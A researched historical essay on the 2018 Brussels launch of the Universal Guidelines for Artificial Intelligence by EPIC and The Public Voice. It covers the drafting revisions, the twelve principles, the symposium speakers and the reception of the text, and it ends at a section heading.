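# The launch of the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Brussels, October 2018

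## What was launched in Brussels, by whom, and in what setting?

The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence (the Guidelines) in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The Guidelines list twelve principles for the design and use of AI systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, runs the coalition. The release took place at a three-hour symposium on AI, ethics and fundamental rights, held alongside the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), the yearly gathering of the world's privacy regulators.

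The Guidelines give individuals rights to transparency and to a human determination. They also give institutions eight obligations, the last of which is to shut down an AI system once people can no longer control it. They prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", a government's use of one general-purpose score for each citizen or resident. The Guidelines are not legally binding. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018), published on the day of the launch, reports the hope of the group's president, Marc Rotenberg, that governments would write the principles into national law and international agreements, and that engineers would build them into systems.

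The Guidelines were finished before the symposium at which they were presented. EPIC's advance notice, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018), gave the release date and reported that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations had already endorsed them.

Most of the available information about that afternoon comes from EPIC and The Public Voice. The main outside source is the conference's host, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its annual report for 2018 cites the coalition's symposium as an example of the meetings held around the conference, and describes the subject as the implications of AI for human rights, consumer protection and competition. The report does not mention the Guidelines, so the account of their release rests on the organisers. The text existed by December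 2018, when *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a comparison of such documents, included it.

### EPIC and The Public Voice

EPIC, founded in 1994, set up The Public Voice in 1996 to give the public a part in decisions about the future of the internet. According to its mission page, The Public Voice uses international conferences, reports and travel funding to bring more non-governmental organisations (NGOs) into meetings where officials make policy. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute funded the project at first, and EPIC later took over the funding through its Public Voice Fund.

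The organisers of the Brussels symposium can fairly be called a coalition, in a loose sense. The Public Voice's *AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights* (2018), the programme they published beforehand, lists ten people as civil society organisers. They came from EPIC and from digital rights and consumer groups on both sides of the Atlantic, including Access Now, Privacy International, the Argentine Asociación por los Derechos Civiles, the Chilean Derechos Digitales and the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue. EPIC handled the practical work, with its international counsel serving as the contact person, and kept the registration list.

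The same programme lists fifteen earlier Public Voice events, from Dubai in 2001 to Hong Kong in 2017. Seven match the city and year of the commissioners' own conference, now called the Global Privacy Assembly, as listed in its *History of the Assembly*: Wroclaw in 2004, Montreal in 2007, Madrid in 2009, Jerusalem in 2010, Punta del Este in 2012, Warsaw in 2013 and Hong Kong in 2017. Public Voice's method was to go where officials were already meeting, and it held other events alongside gatherings such as a ministerial meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Seoul and the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Sharm El Sheikh.

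Civil society groups had little place in the official sessions, which gave them a further reason to organise their own. In 2017, EPIC and 38 other organisations sent the conference a joint letter, which Access Now published. They asked for a civil society member on the programme committee and civil society speakers in most sessions, including closed ones. They also asked the conference to abolish or sharply cut the registration fee for NGOs, and to put its documents online unless publication would do harm.

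The Public Voice's 2017 event in Hong Kong was modest. According to the notice for it, The Public Voice's *39th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2017), it was scheduled to last ninety minutes in a hotel meeting room, and the speakers were to include NGO staff and the heads of the Argentine, French and New Zealand data protection authorities. AI was one of many concerns listed, along with biometric identification, cyberattacks and the manipulation of public opinion. The organisers announced a dialogue but no new declaration. The Brussels event a year later was given twice as much time, dealt only with AI and included the release of the Universal Guidelines.

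### The precedent of Madrid, 2009

The closest model for the Brussels launch is The Public Voice's meeting in Madrid on 3 November 2009, held alongside the 31st commissioners' conference, where the coalition released the Madrid Privacy Declaration. In its release notice, The Public Voice (2009) reported support from over 100 civil society organisations and privacy experts from more than 40 countries, and invited further signatures until late January 2010.

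The Public Voice's *Madrid Privacy Declaration* consists of a preamble on existing law and ten points. Several points restate settled doctrine on fair information practices (duties for those who collect personal data and rights for the people it concerns), independent regulators, and prompt notice to individuals after a data breach. In two points that go well beyond that doctrine, the signatories called for a moratorium and a new international framework for privacy protection. The moratorium would apply to new systems of mass surveillance, including facial recognition, until independent authorities had evaluated them and the public had debated them. Civil society would participate fully in creating the framework.

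EDRi's *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards* describes the day. EDRi (European Digital Rights), a network of rights groups, belonged to the coalition, so it was reporting on its own side's event. It put the audience at almost two hundred. Peter Hustinx, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, gave one of the two keynote speeches. The final panel included Canada's privacy commissioner, the vice-chairman of the EU regulators' joint working group and an official of the Spanish authority. EDRi wrote that all three openly supported the Declaration.

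The Brussels launch repeated much of this design. Civil society wrote the text and collected signatures from many countries, and individual regulators could say publicly that they agreed at a meeting next door to their own. Giovanni Buttarelli, Hustinx's successor, did so in 2018. In both years the commissioners also had their own text on much the same subject. They produced a resolution on privacy standards in Madrid and adopted a declaration on AI in Brussels.

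In 2009 the coalition spoke to privacy regulators about privacy. The Guidelines also deal with public safety, cybersecurity and the accuracy of automated decisions, much of which falls outside a data protection authority's enforcement powers.

### The conference of 2018

The commissioners' conference first met in Bonn in 1979, though EPIC later misstated the year as 1970. A different authority hosts it each year, and since 2003 the members have adopted joint resolutions. The EDPS in Brussels and the Bulgarian data protection commission co-hosted the fortieth meeting in 2018. The Bulgarian commission ran a smaller programme in Sofia with a video link to the main sessions.

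The Brussels week had three parts, and the distinction between them matters for understanding the launch. ICDPPC's *40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2018) gives the timetable.

- The closed session, for accredited members and observers only, filled 22 October and the morning of 23 October at the Palais d'Egmont, a sixteenth-century palace that belongs to the Belgian foreign ministry. Its topic was ethics and artificial intelligence.
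- The public session ran on 24 October and the morning of 25 October in the Hemicycle, the debating chamber of the European Parliament, under the title "Debating Ethics: Dignity and Respect in Data Driven Life". Its speakers included Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web.
- The side events took place on the afternoons of 23 and 25 October, at venues around the city.

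The Guidelines belong to the third group. Going by the two timetables, the regulators finished their closed discussion of AI at 12:30 and went to lunch, and The Public Voice event opened at 14:30. This was a very good slot for reaching regulators while the subject was fresh in their minds. But the event had many competitors. The EDPS counted 44 side events over the two afternoons, including one on 23 October by the regulators' own enforcement network on cooperation over AI.

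The EDPS (2018) reported in a press release of 24 October that 1,132 people had registered for the public session, including 427 from companies, 205 from data protection authorities, 131 from NGOs and 112 from the press. EPIC's fund had supported NGO participation. The NGO delegates came from 85 organisations, a record for the conference, but corporate delegates still outnumbered them by more than three to one.

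EPIC's *ICDPPC 2018 Conference Highlights* (2018), published after the event, gives a higher figure of more than 1,500 participants but does not explain the count. EPIC may have added the 350 people reported at the closed session in the EDPS press release to the 1,132 at the public one. That makes 1,482, but it counts every regulator who stayed for both sessions twice. People who came to Brussels only for side events, or who followed from Sofia, may also account for some of the gap.

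Official attendance figures also differ. The EDPS annual report lists 206 delegates at the closed session, while the press release gave 350, perhaps because the lower number leaves out observers. The report puts attendance at the whole conference at about 1,400. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported over 1,400 delegates in *UK Information Commissioner elected chair of the International Conference*. About 1,400 is the safest total.

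That figure is a total for the week, though, so we can infer very little from it about the audience for the Guidelines. Only people registered for the conference could attend the symposium, and they had to sign up by email by the preceding Friday. EPIC's report gives no headcount for the room.

### What side-event status meant

In a notice on the ICDPPC website, the EDPS said it accepted proposals for these meetings from outside organisers if they were relevant to data protection, privacy and the theme of the public session. It added that it did not "in any way" endorse the events or what people said at them. The organisers were solely responsible for the events and paid all the costs.

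A side event's place on the list meant only that the host had found its topic suitable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Facebook, Mozilla and several law firms held side events on the same terms.

EPIC's announcement said the Guidelines "were announced today at the data protection commissioners conference in Brussels". This is true only in the loose sense that the symposium took place alongside the conference. The commissioners had neither put the Guidelines on their agenda nor approved them, though a reader who did not know the arrangement could easily think otherwise. Buttarelli's endorsement at the symposium was a real gain for the organisers, but the conference he was hosting took no position on the text.

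### Where the launch took place

There are two accounts of the venue. The Public Voice listed it in the programme as the Sax Room of the Palais d'Egmont. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington group that promotes the Guidelines, wrote in *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) that they were released at the commissioners' conference, "held at the European Parliament in October 2018".

The programme is the better guide because the conference used the Parliament only for the public session on 24 and 25 October, and the release was on the 23rd. The Palais d'Egmont was in use for side events that afternoon. The Council of Europe's *Side Event at 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2018) records a session in the palace library from 14:00 to 15:30 on the modernised version of Convention 108, the international treaty on data protection. The session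 overlapped with the first hour of the symposium.

The exact room is somewhat uncertain, because the Sax Room appears only in a document written before the event, and organisers sometimes change rooms. There is little reason to doubt the building. The later version probably arose because people remember the week for its public session, with Tim Cook on stage in the Parliament's chamber.

### Why 2018

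The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, had begun to apply on 25 May 2018, five months before the conference. Regulators had spent years preparing for it and could now consider the issues it left open. The EDPS called laws such as the GDPR only a first step, and had been developing a programme on "digital ethics" since 2015. The commissioners had already discussed AI in Marrakesh in 2016, on the basis of a paper by the EDPS.

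Meanwhile, many governments and organisations were working on principles for AI. The reading list in the Brussels programme includes two statements from 2017, one on algorithmic transparency from the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional body, and the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Japan's government had drafted guidelines for AI research, a UNESCO commission had reported on the ethics of robotics, and in June 2018 the European Commission had appointed an expert group on AI. In the memorandum that accompanied the Guidelines, reprinted by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the organisers called the text timely because governments were developing policy proposals, and offered it as "a public perspective".

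Later counts support the impression of a rush. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a worldwide survey of ethics guidelines, found 84 documents, 88 percent of them issued after 2016. Private companies and government agencies had each produced more than a fifth of them, and non-profit organisations had produced seven. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a count of 117 documents for the years 2015 to 2020, with companies again producing the most. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) lists the Guidelines among more than two dozen sets of principles that governments, companies and non-profit groups had issued by December 2018.

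EPIC called the Guidelines "the first human rights framework for AI", a claim that is hard to accept as it stands. Amnesty International and Access Now had issued the Toronto Declaration, on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, earlier in 2018. The Guidelines' own memorandum lists the declaration among its references, and Access Now helped to organise the symposium. EPIC could reply that the Toronto Declaration deals mainly with discrimination, while the Guidelines cover subjects from transparency to termination. Calling the Guidelines the first broad human rights framework for AI from civil society might have been defensible.

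## How was the text drafted, and what changed before its release?

In the summer before the Guidelines were released, EPIC campaigned for public input into American AI policy. On 10 May 2018 the White House had held a summit on AI and American industry, closed to the public, and announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate federal work. On 4 July six organisations led by EPIC and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and more than 80 individuals, asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a formal round of public comment. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported their complaint that the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" and "fairness" were missing from the official account of the summit.

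ACM SIGAI, in *White House OSTP Petition* (2018), had counted about 75 individual signatures the day before and gave a target of 100. EPIC later wrote of "nearly 100" experts, which is high unless more people signed after ACM SIGAI's count.

The petition contained six questions but no principles. Among the questions were what harms AI could cause, whether existing law was adequate, and how companies and agencies could be more transparent. The Guidelines can reasonably be read as EPIC's own answers, though no known source shows that the drafting began with the petition's questions. However, the first paragraph of the Guidelines ends with a phrase EPIC (2018) had used in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on 21 August, where it wrote that opaque decisions leave people to wonder whether they were "accurate, fair, or even about them".

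On 26 September the government asked for comments, and EPIC (2018) announced that the decision followed its petition. The petition may have helped, but the White House had run a similar consultation in 2016. The petitioners had wanted a debate on national AI policy as a whole, but NITRD NCO (2018), the office that coordinates federal computing research, asked only whether the government should revise its strategic plan for AI research and development.

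The deadline for replies was 26 October, three days after the Brussels launch. In its reply, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), EPIC urged the National Science Foundation to adopt the Guidelines and explained how most of the principles would apply to AI research and development.

### From a one-page request to a public text

According to EPIC's *Cynthia Dwork on AI Guidelines*, Rotenberg asked several groups, including EPIC's Advisory Board, for input on a one-page document of principles for the ethical use of AI. EPIC did not date the request or name the other groups.

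The earliest known version of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a draft with a header dated 9 October and an email address for comments. It already had twelve principles and the date and place of the launch, but the space for signatories was still empty.

Eight days later, the organisers were collecting signatures through other networks. In *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 17 October, CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the OECD, invited its members to sign. It named the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 as the main reference document and planned to propose the Guidelines as a reference for the OECD's work on AI. Eight days was a short time for comments on a text meant to be universal, although the advisers may have seen it earlier.

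At least part of the final text was public by the morning of 22 October. Nexa's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on an Italian mailing list, reproduces the opening paragraph with its last revisions. The draft had listed "fairness, accountability, and democracy" as the rights at stake, and the post has "transparency" in place of "democracy". The post links to the rest of the text without quoting it, so it does not show when the principles were changed.

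The guidelines were open for signature while they were still being revised. The Michael Dukakis Institute was a partner, and its director was due to speak in Brussels. Its *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) reprints the principles in their draft wording and says the document is open for signature. Some early supporters may therefore have endorsed a text that differed from the released one on several points of substance. There is no record of whether the organisers contacted them about the changes.

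It is also unclear who wrote the Guidelines. The Dukakis Institute credited Rotenberg with proposing them. The American Law Institute's member biography, *Marc Rotenberg*, states that he "drafted" them, while Columbia Business School's *Marc Rotenberg* states that he "helped draft" them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which Rotenberg later founded, credits its chair, Lorraine Kisselburgh, with helping to develop them while she was scholar in residence at EPIC in 2018. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg (2021), in *Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights*, wrote that they "helped develop" the text with computer scientists and legal experts. Most likely, Rotenberg and a few colleagues at EPIC wrote the text and others commented on it. The comments do not seem to have been published, so outsiders cannot trace a given change to a given adviser.

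### The twelve principles

The final version of The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) fits on a page. In the order of the text, the principles are:

1. **Transparency:** people have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it.
2. **Human determination:** people have a right to a final determination by a person.
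3. **Identification:** the public must be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system.
4. **Fairness:** systems must not reflect unfair bias or make impermissible discriminatory decisions.
5. **Assessment and accountability:** institutions should deploy a system only after adequate evaluation, and must answer for its decisions.
6. **Accuracy, reliability and validity:** institutions must ensure all three in decisions.
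7. **Data quality:** institutions must establish where data came from and assure its quality and relevance.
8. **Public safety:** institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and put safety controls in place.
9. **Cybersecurity:** institutions must secure systems against attack.
10. **Secret profiling:** no institution may run a secret profiling system.
11. **Unitary scoring:** no national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents.
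12. **Termination:** an institution must shut down a system if human control of it is no longer possible.

The guidelines are short and leave much open, and the organisers explained their interpretation in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018). They did not try to define AI beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making, and they limited the scope to systems that affect people's rights. They preferred the word "institution" to "organization" because it suggests that the obligations are permanent.

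Taken literally, the second principle, on human determination, would give everyone a human decision in every case. The organisers read it much more mildly. They conceded that a human decision is impossible or impractical in many instances, such as in a self-driving car, where nobody can approve each manoeuvre in advance. Where an automated system fails, they wrote, a person must assess the outcome. This makes the principle a right to review after something has gone wrong, which is workable but leaves open who decides that the system has failed. A bank and a person it has refused a loan, for example, will probably disagree about that. In its October comments, EPIC described the right as a form of redress, for instance for someone who loses a job or affordable insurance because data brokers traded a false record.

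The fifth principle is stronger in the memorandum than in the text of the guidelines. The text uses "should" for the evaluation, while the other duties use "must" or refer to an obligation. In the memorandum, however, the organisers explained that a central purpose of the assessment is to decide whether the system should exist at all, and that a project with substantial risks should not go forward. The principle does not specify who carries out the evaluation, so an institution could assess its own product and pass it, although EPIC told the National Science Foundation that assessment results should be public.

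The organisers' reasoning on unitary scoring started from privacy law, where universal identifiers are already suspect because they let an official link records from different parts of someone's life. They considered a universal score worse because it also fixes outcomes in advance across those parts. They saw some risk of such scores in the private sector too, but thought competition and regulation might restrain them there. Nothing comparable restrains a government, so the prohibition applies only to governments.

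They called termination the "ultimate statement of accountability". The memorandum gives it three sentences, and its supporters have since stretched its meaning in different ways. Three days after the launch, EPIC applied it to hiring and pay systems that an assessment has found to be unfair, invalid or discriminatory, even though people still have full control of such systems. In 2021, Kisselburgh and Rotenberg gave examples closer to the plain meaning, including power grid controllers and semi-autonomous weapons.

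### What changed after 9 October

The principles on transparency, human determination and cybersecurity kept their draft wording. The table lists the main changes to the other principles and one change to the preamble.

| Subject | Draft of 9 October | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears responsibility | Institutions that "develop and deploy" AI | Institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" it | Stronger |
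| Identification | Public must know the "true operator" | Public must know the "institution responsible" | Little change |
| Fairness | No "bias" | No "unfair bias" | Weaker, but possible to meet |
| Accountability | Responsibility for decisions | Adds evaluation before deployment | Stronger |
| Accuracy | Includes replicability | Omits replicability | Weaker |
| Data quality | Secondary uses may not exceed the original purpose | Omits this limit | Weaker |
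| Public safety | Assess risks | Assess risks and implement safety controls | Stronger |
| Profiling | No "secret profile on an individual" | No "secret profiling system" | Mixed |
| Scoring | No national "score" | No national "general-purpose score" | Weaker |
| Termination | When the institution "will lose control" | When human control is "no longer possible" | Mostly weaker |

The biggest improvement was the requirement to evaluate a system before deploying it. Under the draft, an institution had to answer for its system's decisions but could deploy the system without first asking whether it should. Adding the word "fund" was also immediately useful, because EPIC could tell the National Science Foundation (NSF) that the Guidelines called on funders like the NSF.

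The most surprising cut is the limit on secondary uses of data, because a privacy organisation made it shortly before addressing privacy regulators. The idea that data collected for one purpose should not serve another goes back to the origins of privacy law. The draft rule was stricter than the classic American version, which allows new uses with the person's consent. There is no published explanation for the cut. One possible reason, though this is only a guess, is that the organisers wanted scientists to sign, and the rule would have prohibited a lot of ordinary machine-learning research, which reuses data that other people collected for other reasons.

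The narrower ban on scoring is easier to defend. Governments score people for many limited purposes, from school examinations to tax audits, and a ban on any national "score" would have covered all of them. But the change also left out some practices that EPIC had fought. EPIC's August letter listed lawsuits seeking documents about the "risk assessments" that US border authorities assign to travellers, and about tools that predict reoffending. These scores each serve a single purpose, so they fall outside the final prohibition, however harmful they are. Other principles, such as transparency and fairness, still apply to them.

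The draft required an institution to terminate a system if it could see that it was going to lose control of it. Under the final wording, the duty begins only once control is impossible, when it may be too late to switch the system off. The final wording also refers to "human control" instead of the institution's control. If criminals took over a system, the institution would have lost control of it, but humans would still be controlling it. However, the draft's phrase "will lose control" depends on a prediction, and an institution could always say that it had not foreseen the problem. A better text would have covered both expected and actual loss of control.

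The revised ban on secret profiling applies to a whole system, so nobody has to prove that a secret file exists on a particular person. But an institution that openly admits to running a profiling system while keeping the individual profiles hidden may have an argument that it complies with the new wording, which it lacked under the old.

### Cynthia Dwork's objection

EPIC published one exchange about the draft before the text was final. Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on data privacy and a member of EPIC's Advisory Board, visited the staff to discuss fairness in algorithms. The resulting blog post is dated 15 October, six days after the draft (EPIC, 2018).

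Dwork saw a difficulty with the fairness principle. Calling an algorithm fair requires something to measure it against, and she said that for fairness there is "no source of ground truth". Someone can check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather, but there is no similar way to find out who deserved a loan or a job offer. The records of past decisions contain the prejudices of the people who made them.

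Rotenberg, a civil liberties lawyer, suggested that the lack of ground truth might be a reason to leave such decisions to people. That wouldn't solve the problem, since human decisions have no ground truth either. Dwork answered that AI systems were little worse than humans, and that "something can be useful without being perfect".

She also doubted the first principle. She supported testing systems and making code available, but did not think transparency would solve the problem and thought it might even be a red herring. She cared more about interpretability, which means understanding why a system treats data as it does, and which access to the code does not provide by itself. Her example was two people in similar situations who get very different results because of one minor factor, such as the region they live in.

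The post quotes the fairness principle with "bias" unqualified, as in the draft. The final text has "unfair bias", and the organisers accepted in the memorandum that all automated systems reflect bias and that there is "no simple answer" to what is unfair. This change fits Dwork's objection well, but no known source shows that she caused it, and there are other possible sources. Google, for example, had already promised to avoid "unfair bias" in its own AI principles in June 2018. If Dwork's comments did influence the final text, they influenced only part of it, because the transparency principle went to Brussels with its wording unchanged.

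### How new were the principles?

In the memorandum, the organisers claimed that the Guidelines include "new principles not previously found in similar policy frameworks". They did not say which ones, but they provided a list of references against which the claim can be tested. The list has since changed. The copy that EPIC attached to its comments of 26 October includes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The version now on The Public Voice's website omits it and adds the Council of Europe's Convention 108 and three other entries.

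Most of the twelve guidelines have clear precedents in earlier sets of principles. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) includes extracts from 22 sets, 16 of them older than the Guidelines. In January 2017, the Association for Computing Machinery issued a statement that held institutions responsible for decisions made by their algorithms and called for explanations, records of where data came from, and testing for discrimination. The engineers' association IEEE wanted registers so that people could always find out who is legally responsible for a system. The Asilomar principles cover safety, security and human control over which decisions to delegate.

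Clarke, an Australian consultant, also scored each document against his own list of 50 principles. The Guidelines scored 14, the third-highest total among the 17 documents up to that date, compared with 11 for Asilomar and 5 for the computing association. This suggests that the Guidelines were broad, at least by Clarke's measure, but not whether any single principle was new.

EPIC later indicated indirectly which of the Guidelines' principles were new. When the Council of Europe drafted a recommendation on AI and human rights, EPIC (2019) found nearly all of the principles in it and asked the Council to add the three that were missing: the bans on secret profiling and unitary scores, and the duty of termination. These three are the best candidates for being new, though the case is stronger for some than for others.

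The rule against secret profiling is the weakest of them. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government proposed five "fair information practices", the first of which banned personal data systems "whose very existence is secret". *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* traces this rule into the Act. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the bill included penalties for officials who kept such a data bank secret. The Privacy Act is on the memorandum's own reference list, and Rotenberg knew the history well. He set out the five practices in *Making AI Fair, and How to Use It* (Rotenberg and Roschelle, 2022). The Guidelines extended the rule by addressing every institution, whereas the Act binds federal agencies, and moved it from stored records to profiling. But the idea was 45 years old, and changing a secret "profile" to a secret "system" after 9 October brought the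 wording closer to the original.

The prohibition on unitary scoring has a closer precedent, which the organisers did not list. In March 2018, seven months before the launch, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body to the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems*. The group wrote that social scoring systems violate equality and freedom in the way that caste systems do, and asked how such uses could be prevented. The Guidelines added a short, flat prohibition that a legislator could copy.

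The termination obligation seems the most likely to be new. Other documents called for human control in general terms. Japan's guidelines called on developers to pay attention to controllability, and the Asilomar principles required strict control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. None of the earlier extracts in Clarke's collection contains a duty to shut down a system once control of it has been lost. However, Clarke printed only summaries of some documents, so their full texts may contain such a clause.

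## What was said at the event, and who endorsed the Guidelines?

The symposium on 23 October began with a keynote by Anita Allen, a professor of law and philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania. Two panels followed, one on AI and existing law and the other on ethics and law. No transcript seems to exist, so we know much more about who spoke than about what they said.

The Public Voice planned twenty minutes for Allen, from 14:30, and eighty minutes for each panel. Speakers sometimes drop out after a programme is written, so the table shows which of them also appear in another account of the event. EPIC named six speakers in its report on the week. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Public Voice* (2018) adds the two moderators and the institute's director. Only one confirmation comes from outside the organisers' circle. The Council of Europe's *Annual global conference of data protection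 authorities* (2018), a notice from the same week, places Alessandro Mantelero at the symposium, presenting the Council's work on AI and data protection.

| Part | Speaker | Office | Named outside the programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynote | Anita Allen | University of Pennsylvania | Yes |
| Panel 1 | Anna Fielder (moderator) | Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue | Yes |
| Panel 1 | Eduardo Bertoni | Head of Argentina's data protection authority | Yes |
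| Panel 1 | Alessandro Mantelero | Council of Europe rapporteur on AI and data protection | Yes |
| Panel 1 | Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin | President of the CNIL, the French data protection authority | No |
| Panel 1 | Hugh Stevenson | US Federal Trade Commission | No |
| Panel 1 | Agustin Reyna | BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation | No |
| Panel 1 | Fanny Hidvégi | Access Now | No |
| Panel 2 | Marc Rotenberg (moderator) | President of EPIC | Yes |
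| Panel 2 | Andrea Jelinek | Chair of the European Data Protection Board | Yes |
| Panel 2 | Elizabeth Denham | UK Information Commissioner | Yes |
| Panel 2 | Helen Dixon | Data Protection Commissioner for Ireland | Yes |
| Panel 2 | Nguyen Anh Tuan | Director of the Michael Dukakis Institute | Yes |
| Panel 2 | Gallia Daor | OECD | No |
| Panel 2 | Valeria Milanes | Asociación por los Derechos Civiles | No |

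The six people with a "no" may well have spoken, because EPIC wrote only that the people it named were "among the panelists". Falque-Pierrotin is the most interesting of them because she chaired the executive committee of the commissioners' conference, and that week the members elected Denham to succeed her. If she spoke, the panels included both the outgoing and the incoming chair.

The line-up was strong for a side event even without her. Jelinek's board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and Dixon's office supervised several of the largest American technology companies in Europe. The Public Voice published the Guidelines, and there is no sign that the regulators on the panels had agreed to do more than speak. The Dukakis Institute overstated the panelists' role when it wrote that "the panelists officially published" the Guidelines.

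### Allen on ethics and law

Allen, the keynote speaker, sat on EPIC's board of directors. The next day she also gave the opening presentation at the public session in the European Parliament, which makes it hard to establish what she said at which event.

*Debating Ethics and Digital Life* (Allen, 2019), an essay in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, is the main source for her views. According to a note in the essay, the text is based on a lecture in Brussels on 23 October 2018. That is the date of the Public Voice keynote, but the content better fits the European Parliament talk the next day. Allen wrote that her assigned topic was "the nature of ethics in general", and she never mentioned the Guidelines, which would be odd in a keynote at their launch. The essay also covers questions listed on the ICDPPC page for the Parliament talk, such as who defines ethics and how ethics relates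 to law. EPIC quoted a line from the Parliament speech, about ethics as the "ideal foundation" of law and professional standards, that is nearly identical to a sentence in the essay.

The essay is probably Allen's talk of 24 October with the wrong date, though she may have used the same material twice. It is good evidence of what she thought that week, but less so of what she told the symposium.

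In the essay, Allen treated law and ethics as two ways of dealing with the same human problems. People who break the law can face official penalties such as fines or prison, while those who breach ethics, which has no official authority, face shame and exclusion. She outlined an old dispute about whether a law has to be ethical to count as law. In the natural law tradition, laws are rules of reason that need no act of a legislature. Critics reply that this confuses law with morality and could make law less effective. Legal positivists hold that even an unjust law has authority if a legitimate sovereign made it, and their critics reply that this can dignify tyranny. Allen did not take a side, saying that the audience had come to discuss digital ethics, not to challenge the validity of Europe's newly updated data protection law.

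Allen responded to relativism, the view that no ethical standard holds for everyone. A relativist can ask whose rules count in a diverse world, and can conclude that "ethics" is just a name for what powerful people want. Allen answered that the human rights declarations adopted since the Second World War contain principles, such as dignity, privacy and equality, that are "virtually universal", even if the details differ between countries. This only partly answers the relativist, because two governments can both commit to privacy and still disagree about whether a particular camera network violates it. Such disagreements are common in AI policy.

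Allen also wondered why regulators were discussing ethics. In her experience, professions and governments turn to ethics after a scandal, such as widespread financial fraud or cruelty by medical researchers. She hoped the regulators were acting before a disaster this time, but recent problems such as data breaches and election interference made her doubt it.

She most feared that the talks in Brussels would turn into "a negotiation of sorts" between defenders of privacy and those who would profit from dropping the rules on consent and accountability. She accepted that practical ethics may require compromises, but thought people should be slow to call a right unworkable just because it constrains a company or a government.

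### The panels and "GDPR+"

The organisers asked the first panel to review what AI means for human rights, consumer protection and competition, and how authorities could enforce existing laws against it. The speakers were well suited to these topics, as they included two data protection authorities, a consumer group's competition specialist and an official of the American consumer protection agency. No available account attributes a particular statement to any of them.

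For the second panel, the organisers wanted to find ways to "supplement ethical obligations with legal ones". They wanted enforceable duties because a company can abandon its own ethical principles whenever it likes.

EPIC reported that participants agreed the GDPR was a baseline but thought future AI regulation would have to go beyond it, and that they informally called the improved model "GDPR+". EPIC did not record who came up with the name or what the "plus" would contain, but some of the Guidelines are obvious candidates. The GDPR governs personal data, so it does little about a machine that injures someone without processing any such data, and it contains no general duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control. The name also helps defend existing data protection, because anyone who accepts the GDPR as the minimum can't offer a code of ethics in exchange for weakening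 it.

In *Choose Humanity*, his opening speech to the public session on 24 October, Buttarelli (2018) acknowledged some regulators' fear that ethics might be a "Trojan Horse" that would weaken laws like the GDPR. He added that some companies had seen a chance to equate ethics with vagueness. He believed that ethics come "before, during and after the law", shaping how people write, interpret and revise laws, and filling the gaps.

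Buttarelli agreed with the symposium that the law was only a minimum, but he was less definite about what should be added to it. He observed that the GDPR concerns individual rights, so it helps less where data processing affects society as a whole. "Perhaps ethics will fill that void," he said. He did not think self-regulation alone was enough, but the organisers asked more plainly for new legal duties.

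Jelinek may also have said at the symposium that, in data protection, acting ethically is "as important as being compliant with laws". *Ethics takes to the stage at the 40th International Conference*, a blog post by the law firm Allen & Overy, quotes her as saying this at "a side event". The remark would fit the second panel, but there were dozens of side events that week and the firm did not name which one.

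### Rotenberg at the closing session

Rotenberg also presented the Guidelines at the main conference. ICDPPC lists him on a panel in the Parliament's chamber about regulators' role in governing digital ethics. Denham moderated it, and the other panellists included Jelinek, the privacy commissioners of Canada and the Philippines, and Julie Brill of Microsoft. He probably made the remarks in EPIC's *Rotenberg Addresses Role of Civil Society, Ethics at Commissioner's Conference* (2018) on this panel. EPIC places them at the closing session.

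According to EPIC, Rotenberg said from the stage that governments and industry could not have this conversation on their own, because "democratic legitimacy requires public participation". EPIC and its allies had made the same complaint a year earlier in a joint letter to the conference. Rotenberg also thanked Buttarelli and the commissioners for supporting The Public Voice.

He then described how the Guidelines combined existing legal rights with ethical guidelines from computer science and human rights. He said that ethics tells us both what the law is and "what the law should be". The first claim is hard to defend outside the natural law tradition, since a bad statute is still law. The second is much less controversial and describes the Guidelines well, because most of the twelve principles were not yet general legal duties for AI systems and the organisers were arguing that they should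 be.

### The endorsements by Buttarelli and Allen

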